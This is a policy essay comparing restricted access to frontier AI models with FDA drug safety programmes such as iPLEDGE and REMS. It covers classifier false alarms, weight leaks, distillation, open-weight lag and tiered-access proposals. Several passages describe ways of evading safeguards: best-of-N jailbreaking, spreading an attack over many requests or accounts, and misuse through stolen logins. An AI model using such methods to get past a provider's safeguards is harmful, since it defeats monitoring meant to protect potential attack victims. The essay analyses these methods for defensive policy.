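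The evidence on missed attacks is encouraging but limited. One outside tester sent Fable 5 harmful requests about cyberattacks, either plainly worded or using one of 30 published jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. People seeking a reward spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. The first tester used single requests, but an attacker can spread an attempt over many requests.

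Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider handles a million sessions, its classifiers flag 4% of them, and one session in 10,000 belongs to an attacker. Even if the classifiers catch all 100 attacker sessions, these make up only one in 400 of the 40,000 flagged. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each flagged session would need more than 3,300 hours. Automatic transfer lets the provider handle nearly all of these sessions without human review, but then nobody finds out which 100 came from attackers.

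Honest users and attackers also respond to a block in the same way. When iPLEDGE refuses an authorisation, somebody can usually find the missing fact, such as a test result the doctor forgot to enter. A person blocked by a classifier has no missing fact to supply. Anthropic advises users to edit the message and try again, which is also what attackers do. In one method, best-of-N jailbreaking, the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. Partly to disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic now charges for some requests that it refuses before the model has written anything, but only in the subjects where its false-positive rates are lowest. The charge makes probing more expensive, but the provider still has to look at many requests together to tell a persistent attacker from a frustrated student.

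### Faster than a pharmacy

A pharmacist who has handed over 30 days of isotretinoin has no further control over it until the patient returns. A hosted model supplies one answer at a time, so the provider can refuse any request and can consider earlier requests when deciding. The provider can also change the rules for everyone quickly. Anthropic replaced its biology classifier within two months of launch, whereas the changes to iPLEDGE that FDA approved in February 2026 were not due to start until November.

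An AI provider can withdraw a product completely, whereas a drug manufacturer's recall does not remove tablets from patients' cupboards. On 12 June 2026, three days after launch, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user. The US government, reacting to Amazon's findings, had applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models, inside the United States as well as abroad. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

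If Anthropic's account records had included verified nationality, it could have kept serving many of its American customers during the suspension. Instead, they lost the model for almost three weeks because of a condition that did not apply to them. Similarly, isotretinoin patients with correct paperwork could not get their drug when the iPLEDGE database failed in 2021. Cutting off access also does not remove answers that users have already saved.

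### Customers who keep their own records

Checking each request separately misses some of the most serious misuse. A spy or an extortionist can divide a campaign into many ordinary-looking tasks and spread them over several accounts. A thief using a company's stolen login may look like an employee until someone compares the traffic with the company's usual pattern. Anthropic therefore began keeping all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, including traffic from businesses that previously had zero-retention agreements.

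Many businesses objected, especially banks, hospitals and others whose regulators limit who may see their data. Less than three months after the launch, CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that Anthropic had backed down. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced Private Safety Processing, which is meant to monitor use for safety without keeping customers' prompts and outputs. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, as of November 2026 the 30-day retention rule remains the default, but eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models without retention for their own internal applications. Classifiers still check each of these customers' requests, but Anthropic has no stored traffic to search for patterns across requests.

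Anthropic plans to replace this exemption with the system described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It designed the system with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks. The customer can keep the records in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic and sends any warning to the customer, whose staff decide what it means. Anthropic does not require its own employees to review anything.

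Sending warnings to the customer should work well against a stolen login or a rogue employee, because the customer wants to catch both. It would work badly if the customer's managers were behind the misuse, since they would receive the warnings about themselves. A pharmacy also holds its own records, but the manufacturer can audit them. The makers of fast-acting fentanyl missed even widespread violations when there was no independent check. An AI provider could reduce the risk by requiring customers to report how they resolved each serious warning and by asking an outside auditor to check a sample.

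Models outside the provider's control are a larger gap. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of governing AI while people use it, such as monitoring requests, verifying which model is running and enforcing limits. Major providers already use the technology for fifteen of them commercially. That finding covers whether the technology is available, not how well it resists attack, and Ansari concludes that it holds only when the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium skill. None of the twenty was adequate against a skilled state that runs the model itself. Retraining a model can also remove its built-in safeguards. A person who runs an open-weight model at home sends no requests to a provider, so there is no account to suspend or log to review.

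### Who reads the drug programmes' records

Drug manufacturers must assess their own programmes and send the results to FDA. To see whether this worked, the HHS Office of Inspector General in 2013 examined the latest assessments for 49 REMS approved between 2008 and 2011, and FDA's reviews of them. FDA's reviewers had concluded that 7 programmes met all their goals and 21 did not. They could not tell for 17 and gave no verdict on 4. Of the 19 programmes with elements to assure safe use, one met all its goals.

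Of the 49 assessments, 23 left out information that FDA had requested. FDA received neither figure from the manufacturer that should have counted its barred pharmacies and compared shipments with orders. FDA's reviewers recommended telling the manufacturer about the gap in only 6 of the 23 cases. Ten assessments arrived 3 to 70 days late. FDA missed its own 60-day target in 28 of the 29 reviews subject to it. Of 22 deficiencies that FDA had noted in earlier assessments, 19 appeared again in the next one.

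FDA had little power over the content because its lists of requested information were not binding. It could fine a manufacturer for missing a deadline but had never done so. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that FDA ask Congress for the power to enforce the lists. According to the office, FDA had carried out that recommendation, and another on timely reviews, by March 2025. The recommendation was only to ask, so this does not show that Congress granted the power.

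These results do not mean that 42 of the 49 programmes failed to protect patients. The inspector general relied on FDA reviewers' judgments, and for three programmes the assessment came too early to draw any conclusion. When reviewers found that a programme had missed its goals, the most common reason was that patients or prescribers did not know the risks well enough. This failure of education may or may not have led to injuries.

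FDA had no reliable way to tell whether the parts of a REMS worked. It had promised a plan for measuring this but had not produced one. The law required it to evaluate the safe-use elements of at least one drug a year, and by the end of 2011 it had done so once, for isotretinoin. Even then it lacked figures on how the drug had been used before the programme. Surveys were the usual substitute, and FDA had found that some were too small or reached the wrong people. The inspector general's 2020 report on the opioid programmes found much the same weakness.

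### The logic model

Assessment plans for later programmes still focused mainly on whether the programmes were running as designed. Huynh, Toyserkani and Morrato (2021), in *Pragmatic applications of implementation science frameworks to regulatory science*, sorted 674 measures from the plans of 23 programmes that FDA approved between 2014 and 2018, and found fewer measures of patients' health than of programme operation. The plans also did not test the assumptions behind the design. An assessment could therefore show that every pharmacy was certified without showing whether certification made patients safer.

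FDA responded to this problem with draft guidance on the REMS logic model (2024). A logic model is a diagram that links a programme's goal to the activities meant to achieve it and the outcomes that should follow. The designers write down beforehand what they believe about the risk, what ordinary medical care already does about it, and why each requirement should reduce the risk that remains. Toyserkani and colleagues compare this to a clinical trial protocol, in which researchers commit to a hypothesis and a method of testing it before they see any results.

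Drawing such a diagram for fentanyl would have led people to ask how a doctor's signature was supposed to keep the drug from patients without opioid tolerance, and which record would show that it had failed.

FDA has already used the model to end a programme. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia that has not responded to other treatment, can cause a dangerous fall in the white blood cells that fight infection. The programme required prescribers, patients and pharmacies to enrol, and it collected blood counts. FDA asked whether the assumptions behind these controls, which began in 1989, still held. In November 2024 its advisers largely agreed that ordinary care now dealt with the risk, and FDA then dropped the REMS. The case is good evidence that the model can expose an outdated restriction, but weaker evidence that it improves new ones, since the guidance is recent and still a draft.

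### What an AI assessment would report

A similar report on a restricted AI model could use FDA's categories. The table applies the five that FDA uses for drugs and adds the burden on users, which the law also requires FDA to consider.

| Category | Drug example | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Outreach | Whether training material reached prescribers | Share of eligible hospitals and utilities that know they can apply |
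| Operations | Pharmacies certified and barred | Accounts admitted, refused, suspended and reinstated; share of serious warnings that a person reviewed, and how quickly |
| Knowledge | Survey of doctors on the drug's risks | Whether approved users know which systems they may test |
| Safe use | Share of fentanyl patients who were opioid-tolerant | Share of sampled security jobs with the system owner's written permission |
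| Outcomes | Pregnancies during isotretinoin treatment | Attacks traced to the model, and flaws that defenders repaired with it |
| Burden | Treatment delayed by a missed deadline | Share of blocked requests that an independent reviewer judges harmless, by profession |

The provider should also measure what its classifiers miss. It can have testers send harmful requests through ordinary accounts without warning the staff who review flags. Usage figures from before a restriction begins are just as important. FDA could not judge the isotretinoin programme properly without figures from before it began, and a provider that already has a public model can easily collect them before changing the rules.

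The report should also state the assumptions behind the restrictions. Anthropic restricts Fable 5 because it assumes the model can help attackers in ways other models cannot. The company tested this assumption after the Amazon report by running the same tasks on weaker models, and it could repeat the test every few months with the best downloadable models. If those models can give attackers the same help, the restriction mostly burdens honest users, and Anthropic should relax it, as FDA did with clozapine.

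In the United States, the natural recipient of the report is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has tested Fable 5's safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considers them extraordinarily strong. In June Anthropic promised to give designated government partners early access to major new models and their safeguards, and to tell them about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. These promises are voluntary and do not cover wrongly blocked users or the share of warnings that anyone reviews. A law could specify the report's contents, the sample sizes and a deadline for the agency's reply, since FDA's experience suggests that manufacturers leave out what they can.

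An independent auditor could read a sample of conversations at the provider's premises and give the agency only the counts, so the government would not hold users' requests. The row on outcomes is the hardest to fill because victims report attacks to the police or a cybersecurity agency, if at all, and seldom know which model the attacker used. Investigators would have to match those reports with the provider's logs within 30 days, unless the conversation had been flagged.

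## What copying does to restricted distribution

A provider can check and log requests only while the model runs on computers it controls. Restricting drugs is easier because someone has to manufacture, pack and ship every capsule, and auditors can count them. Someone who steals a bottle of thirty capsules has to steal another when they run out.

Model weights can be copied without using up the original. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in August 2026, has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they take up about 320 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Running the model takes a server with several specialised processors, so hardware still limits how much work the holder of a copy can do, but it hardly limits how many people can hold a copy.

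Nobody can recall copies of a model's weights. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 for every user in June because it still controlled the weights. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor use, control access, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute.

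A restricted ability can reach unapproved people in three ways. Someone may obtain the weights or train another model to imitate the restricted one, or a rival may develop the same ability independently. A developer can guard against the first two, with varying success, but cannot control the third.

### When the weights get out

In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models only to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later, someone posted the files on a public message board where people who had never applied could download them, so one careless or disloyal recipient was enough to undo the vetting of all the others.

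An intelligence service that stole a leading model's weights would have good reason to keep them secret, and the developer might not notice the theft because it would still have its own copy. The number of models on public download sites therefore doesn't show how many have been stolen.

Developers often publish weights on purpose, and Z.ai did so after a brief experiment with tiered access. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments, while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards. The company then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute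 them. Two weeks may be enough to test a model, but it is a very short time to repair the software the model can attack.

Z.ai's argument for publishing the weights, as the reporters Baptista and Chen describe it, was that developers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few makers of closed models should not control those tools. The argument has some force, because these defenders are the least likely to have a place in a programme like Project Glasswing, but publishing the weights gave attackers the same tool.

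Developers of biological tools have not been noticeably more careful. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. It found no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how easily people could get it, which suggests that developers were not matching access to risk.

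### Full copies, hosted use and licences

Carter and Butchello set lighter checks for hosted biological tools than for downloadable ones. A hosted tool may go to everyone who could have downloaded a tool one risk level lower. The table also gives their advice on licences.

| Risk level | Who may receive the full model | Who may use a hosted version | Licence terms on sharing the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
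| 1, very low | Everyone | Everyone | An open licence, such as MIT, is acceptable |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone | Recipients may share it only with other identifiable, legitimate users |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users | No further sharing |
| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | No further sharing |

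The "full model" in the table means the code, the training data and the weights. Carter and Butchello point out that withholding only the weights may achieve little, because a competent user with enough computing power can train an equivalent model from the code and data. They suggest asking for a signature instead of a click on "I agree" for the two upper levels. A developer could also let approved users work with the weights inside a protected system that blocks downloads. Standard licences for such tools don't yet exist.

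A ban on resharing resembles the contracts that stop wholesalers from shipping isotretinoin to uncertified pharmacies, but it is much weaker. A wholesaler that breaks its contract can lose its next delivery, a threat that doesn't work on someone who already has the model. If the developer can work out whose copy leaked, the licence gives it a named person to sue, but it does little about strangers who have since downloaded the file. The protected system is therefore the better of the two suggestions for the riskiest tools. It replaces downloads with hosted access, though this makes it harder for scientists to modify a model or check each other's results.

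### Imitation

A competitor can copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Developers often use distillation legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, and reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was distilling American models. Both companies compete with the firms they accused, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much the resulting models improved. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro now leads the open-weight models, and nobody outside the company can say how much of its ability came from Claude's answers.

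Anthropic's figures work out at an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could send. A provider therefore has to compare many accounts to notice imitation. Imitation is easier to notice with a restricted model, because the provider has a couple of hundred approved organisations to watch instead of millions of customers. An imitator also needs an approved account to collect the restricted answers. But a competitor can instead imitate a public model's general programming skill and add the security training itself.

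Z.ai did that last part openly. Axios reports that it trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by having it practise on cyber tasks in controlled environments. No rule about who may use Claude could have prevented this.

### A rival with the same ability

Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview applied to one company's model, and a competitor reached a similar level almost at once. Two closed models of April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had observed since it began testing. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports scores for both. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. On a set of 285 hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview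 65.6%, a difference not much larger than the margins of error. CAISI ran both models with some of their safeguards off, so the scores reflect their ability rather than what the public could obtain.

By late June OpenAI had a more permissive cyber model that beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). OpenAI also requires organisations to register for its strongest cyber models, so this did not make the capability available to everyone. But Anthropic's restriction could now be no more effective than OpenAI's at limiting access to it.

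### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking an open-weight model's score and finding the first closed model that reached it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this with a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's estimates, gives an average general lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

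The lag is longer in cybersecurity. AISI gave models 70 short tasks and several simulated company networks to attack. GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model of June 2026, performed like closed models four to seven months older. Through most of 2025, open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2's cyber ability also matched that of an older closed model, Claude Opus 4.6, from February. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

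Open-weight models may be further behind than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. CAISI saw a similar pattern with GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had placed between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for programming. On a programming test that CAISI had never published, GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6. The 64 days in Raschka's comparison therefore probably understate the lag for most practical work.

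### Patents, generics and counterfeits

Drug companies also face copies, but they know roughly when to expect them. A patent normally lasts twenty years from filing, and cheaper generic versions follow when it expires. An AI developer that restricts a model has no such date, and copies arrive within months.

Generic drugs also stay in the safety programme because FDA attaches the conditions to the drug, not the brand. Anthropic's conditions bind only its own customers, and Z.ai published an equivalent model without them. Open-weight models also tend to be cheaper. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

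Counterfeit drugs, like open-weight models, bypass the restricted distribution programme. But a counterfeiter has to buy ingredients, press every tablet and smuggle it to a buyer, and the tablets may contain the wrong dose, while a copy of a model's weights works exactly as well as the original.

### Calculating the lead

Since an equivalent will probably appear anyway, restricting a model mainly buys time. To estimate how much, count the months between the model's restricted release and the day anyone can get an equivalent without approval, then subtract the months a defender waits for access. The remainder is that defender's protected lead. If an open equivalent follows in six months and enrolling defenders takes two, the protected lead is four months:

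6 − 2 = 4

The first number depends on whichever route is fastest. If a rival would publish an equivalent after six months but a thief posts the weights after three, the lead shrinks to one month. The defender also has to use the lead to fix its systems. In the original example, a hospital supplier that needs three months to find its flaws, repair them and deliver the updates would finish a month early. One that needs five months would finish a month late, but whatever it had repaired by then would still be protected.

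The developer has little influence over how soon the model is copied but a good deal over how long enrolment takes. Cutting enrolment from two months to two weeks adds six weeks to the lead, and no improvement in the model's security is certain to add as much. Long reviews therefore do more harm in a programme that may be obsolete within half a year than in iPLEDGE, which has run since 2006.

### The lead on Claude Mythos Preview

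Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into one index and drew a trend line from early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. If the trend had continued, models would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026. If enrolment takes two months, about five months of that lead remain, or one to eleven months across the interval.

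The actual lead was shorter than even this estimate. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in late August, less than five months after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners on 7 April. Subtracting the same two months for enrolment leaves a lead of under three months. The estimate should have been cautious, because the trend follows the best models, which are closed. An open-weight model that trailed them by another four months would not have arrived until about March 2027.

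How closely GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview depends on the test. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic staff, concludes that comparable models "have now arrived", in this case without meaningful safeguards against misuse. Vonk (2026) relays their counts in *Open weights, no brakes*. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On 100 tasks drawn from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 scored zero. Epoch AI's broader index is less favourable to GLM-5.3. If the lag of six to seven months it shows is counted back from the August release, GLM-5.3 had only reached the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Attackers who mainly need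 working exploits would care more about the exploit tests than the index.

The lead also varied between defenders. The first partners in Project Glasswing had almost five months before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, and the roughly 150 organisations that joined in June had less than three. Security professionals who first became eligible for the Mythos models on 6 October, when Anthropic reorganised its verification programme, had no lead, because anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3 for more than a month.

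The first partners made use of their exclusive access. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed 142% more high- and critical-severity flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. Exclusive access may not explain the whole increase, since Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models were already good at finding flaws. When Mythos Preview was used on curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

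Epoch AI is much more confident that Mythos Preview improved at writing exploits than at finding bugs. So the restriction probably did more by keeping its exploit-writing ability from attackers than by giving defenders a unique way to find bugs. This supports the tougher checks that OpenAI and Anthropic now set for people who want to write exploits.

### Whether a few months are worth the cost

A lead this short may not justify the applications, refusals and blocked work. If open-weight models matched a restricted ability after 64 days, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did with Fable 5.1's general score, an organisation that spent two months enrolling would have a lead of about four days. The organisations that wait longest for approval would bear most of the burden and get the least protection. They include the small security teams and open-source developers Z.ai claims to speak for.

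Repairs can also take longer to reach users than the lead lasts. In an October 2026 report on Epoch AI's list, GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for Firefox that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Even if a defender finds and repairs a flaw during the protected months, customers who install the update late can therefore still be attacked.

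A repair that reaches users, however, keeps working after the lead has ended. Attackers who downloaded GLM-5.3 in August could not use it against flaws that Glasswing's partners had already closed on their customers' machines. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) treats the wave of critical disclosures that followed in October, known as "Black October", as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. The timing fits the end of the lead, but it doesn't prove that open-weight models caused the wave, since defenders with AI tools were also finding and disclosing flaws faster than before. Lambert takes the strain on emergency response teams as a sign that the system is working.

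The case for restriction is therefore good when approval takes days and defenders can deliver repairs within weeks, and poor when either takes months.

Biology may be different, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. A software company can repair a flaw in a few weeks, but developing a vaccine usually takes much longer than any of these leads last. But someone who wants to cause biological harm still needs materials and laboratory skill. Chan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 153 people in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In another study, novices with such models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biological tasks as those with only the internet.

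Physical controls can still work after a biological model has leaked. Chan and colleagues consider DNA synthesis the natural place for a safeguard because it is where a digital design becomes a molecule. A company that makes DNA to order ships a physical product to a known customer, and it can refuse the order whichever model produced the design. Benchtop machines that make DNA weaken this control because their owners don't have to order it from a company.

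## Setting limits on a product with no fixed use

A developer that keeps its model's weights secure still has to decide what to restrict. For a drug, FDA and the manufacturer can specify the restrictions because they know what the drug is for, how much a patient should take and what injury it can cause. iPLEDGE requires pregnancy tests, for example, because isotretinoin causes birth defects. A general AI model has no approved use and no standard dose, and the harm it can do depends on what someone asks it for.

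### Off-label prescribing

Doctors often prescribe drugs off-label, meaning in ways FDA has not approved. More than half of all cancer drug use is off-label. FDA approves a drug for particular uses after reviewing the benefits and risks of each. According to FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*, clinicians may then generally prescribe it to treat a different disease, in a different form or at a different dose if they judge this medically appropriate. The Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* explains that FDA regulates the product but has traditionally not regulated the practice of medicine.

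Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, compared about 1.6 million American outpatient prescriptions from 2016 to 2021 with the drugs' approved uses. A quarter went to patients who had none of the conditions on the label. This estimate is conservative because it counts a prescription as on-label if the patient has any approved condition, even if the doctor was treating something else. When they counted only the condition linked to the prescription, 44% were off-label. Some drugs are mostly prescribed off-label. The FDA approved trazodone for depression in 1981, but doctors commonly prescribe it for insomnia and anxiety. Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe (2025), in *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending*, estimate that at least 85% of the roughly 24 million trazodone prescriptions filled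 in 2019 were off-label.

Restrictions that target a danger rather than a use work better when doctors prescribe off-label. A pregnancy test protects a fetus whether the patient takes isotretinoin for acne or another skin disease. The rule that patients must already be opioid-tolerant to receive fast-acting fentanyl likewise applies whatever the cause of their pain.

A general model has no specific use or danger on which rule-writers can base limits. It has no label, so no use of it is off-label, and no single test would reveal a harmful request the way a blood test reveals a pregnancy. The closest equivalent to a dose limit is a cap on the number of requests, but a single answer may be enough to do harm, and harmless answers do not become dangerous in large numbers.

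### Which product the rule covers

Drug law also has a clear object, which Carpenter and Ezell call the regulated unit. For medicines, that unit is the molecule, even more than the firm that makes it. Every patient takes the same molecule, so FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients to draw conclusions about the drug.

Businesses and users all along the supply chain can change an AI product. A company can fine-tune a model by training it further on the company's own data, or connect it to software that lets it run programs and browse the internet. Either step can make the model more dangerous, so a regulator has to decide whether the result is a new product that needs its own approval. But a newly trained model with nearly the same design and data as an old one might not count as new. If testers find that one version helps attackers, the regulator also needs to know how many other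 versions the finding applies to.

Carpenter and Ezell add that the organisations deploying a model are often not the ones that built it. A deployer may choose its own monitoring and safeguards, which affect the risk, but it usually has less expertise than the developer and cannot see the developer's private information about the model. By contrast, a pharmacy dispenses isotretinoin capsules as the manufacturer made them. Carpenter and Ezell do not think these problems rule out regulation, and they mention research into models that are harder to modify, though it is unclear how much this will help.

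Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, so whether they count as one product or two depends on whether a rule applies to model weights or to finished services. The American export controls of June 2026 covered both models.

### Four places to attach a tier

A developer can restrict a whole model, a subject, a group of users, or the actions a model may take. Each choice tends to block some harmless use and let through some harmful use.

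| Tier attached to | Example | Harmless use it tends to block | Harmful use it tends to let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | GPT-Rosalind, for approved organisations only | Ordinary work by anyone outside those organisations | Similar help from a general model |
| Subject | Fable 5's biology classifier | Questions that share vocabulary with a dangerous topic | Harmful questions that look like another subject |
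| User | OpenAI's cybersecurity programme | Work by honest people who lack the right employer or documents | Requests from a dishonest insider or a stolen account |
| Actions and tools | A limit on how long a model may act without a person's approval | Routine automation | Advice that the user carries out by hand |

Restricting a whole model is the simplest limit, because the developer does not have to judge each question. It suits a specialised product, which few people outside the field need. OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind for biology and drug discovery, and since September 2026 it has been available worldwide to eligible organisations, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

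*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) would extend the approach to all AI systems. Tier 1, for learning, would consist of small models that anyone could download and use anonymously. Tier 2, for research and development, would require registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. Tier 3 would limit the most capable systems to vetted organisations, whose use would be logged and governed by contracts, and the weights would not be public. Independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes would assign the tiers.

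Each system gets a provisional tier from 1 to 3 on four scales: its capability, its autonomy, how serious the consequences are in the field where it works, and its declared use and record of safety. The highest one decides:

T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_domain, T_use and safety)

A homework assistant might have modest abilities but run for hours without supervision, send messages and buy things. If it scored 2 for capability, 3 for autonomy, 1 for domain and 1 for declared use, its autonomy score would put it in tier 3. Declaring an educational purpose would not change this, because a declared purpose can raise a system's tier but never lower it. That rule is sensible given how unreliable the signed statements in the fentanyl programme were.

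The maximum rule works badly for a general model, because one that is dangerous only in virology would land in tier 3 for novelists and accountants too. Good safeguards can broaden access within a model's tier but can't move it to a lower one, so the public would apparently lose Fable 5 despite its classifiers. Toh and Jain also express permitted access as a function that falls as capability, autonomy and consequences rise, reaching zero at a maximum safe capability. They give no numbers, so the function shows the direction of the policy but not where any boundary lies. They accept that some weights will leak, that some developers will publish theirs anyway, and that the scheme would concentrate the strongest systems in fewer hands.

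Subject tiers restrict some subjects without closing the whole model, but they depend on where the developer draws the line. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its product manager Dianne Penn said it was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), and some legitimate science and security work went to a weaker model as a result. In August the company sent fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that by September some users could also expect roughly 60% fewer interventions in cybersecurity. Such large changes within three months suggest that the original limits covered a lot of harmless work.

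User tiers change how strictly the subject filters apply. When OpenAI approves a security professional, its classifiers block fewer of that person's requests, though the company still restricts those that could enable real-world harm. This helps people who can get approval, but in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a researcher complains that academics outside the major centres, including in Brazil, face blanket refusals on routine biomedical work. We can't tell from one complaint how common this is, but it is the kind of error one would expect from vetting by institution.

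To limit what a model can do, a provider needs a way to rank its actions, and Toh and Jain's autonomy scale provides one. At level 0 a system only answers prompts. At level 1 it uses tools within a single exchange, with a person's confirmation, and at level 2 it carries out plans with human checkpoints. At level 3 it works for long periods with authority to act on outside systems, and at level 4 it can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is deployed. Toh and Jain use the scale to classify whole systems, but a provider could also use it to set limits for each account. For example, it could let anyone ask how a software flaw works but allow only vetted testers to have the model attack a live network.

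People can get around limits on a model's actions by copying its answer and doing the rest by hand, or by connecting the model to tools with their own software. These limits should therefore work better in cybersecurity, where attackers gain a lot from speed and scale, than in biology, where a person still does most of the laboratory work.

### Wybitul's access controls

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes combining subject and user tiers. The paper's example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Either a vaccine researcher or someone who wants to alter a virus might ask it. The provider can't tell which from the question, and anything the user adds about their purpose could be false. Wybitul proposes that the provider refuse such questions by default and answer them for people whose credentials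 it has checked.

The provider first sorts sensitive knowledge into categories with the help of experts. In biology, the experts could start from existing biosafety levels and government rules on dangerous research. But those rules mostly classify whole organisms or chemicals, so the experts would have to divide the knowledge about each one into smaller pieces, such as how to obtain materials or operate special equipment. They would then judge how often people use each piece for harmless and for harmful purposes. As evidence that this can work, Wybitul cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lists the ingredients of banned weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

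Each category then gets a required credential. In the paper's example, basic biology needs none, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR need an identity check, and viral surface proteins need a biosafety certification. A commercial identity check costs less than $2 per user and mainly deters misuse and leaves a trail for investigators. The biosafety certificate is closer to a prescriber's training because it shows that the holder has learned to handle dangerous material, but it is no better evidence of good intentions than the identity check. Some countries have no equivalent certificate, so Wybitul suggests approving researchers there manually.

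The system classifies the model's answer, not the wording of the user's question, and then checks whether the user holds the credential for that category. Wybitul considers three ways of classifying. A provider could train a separate model for each level of access, which is secure but would mean maintaining dozens of models. It could run a classifier on the output, as developers already do, but the classifier is often less capable than the model, and an attacker can exploit the difference. Or it could store each kind of sensitive knowledge in its own part of the model and detect when that part becomes active. An attacker who kept that part inactive to avoid detection would also lose access to the knowledge.

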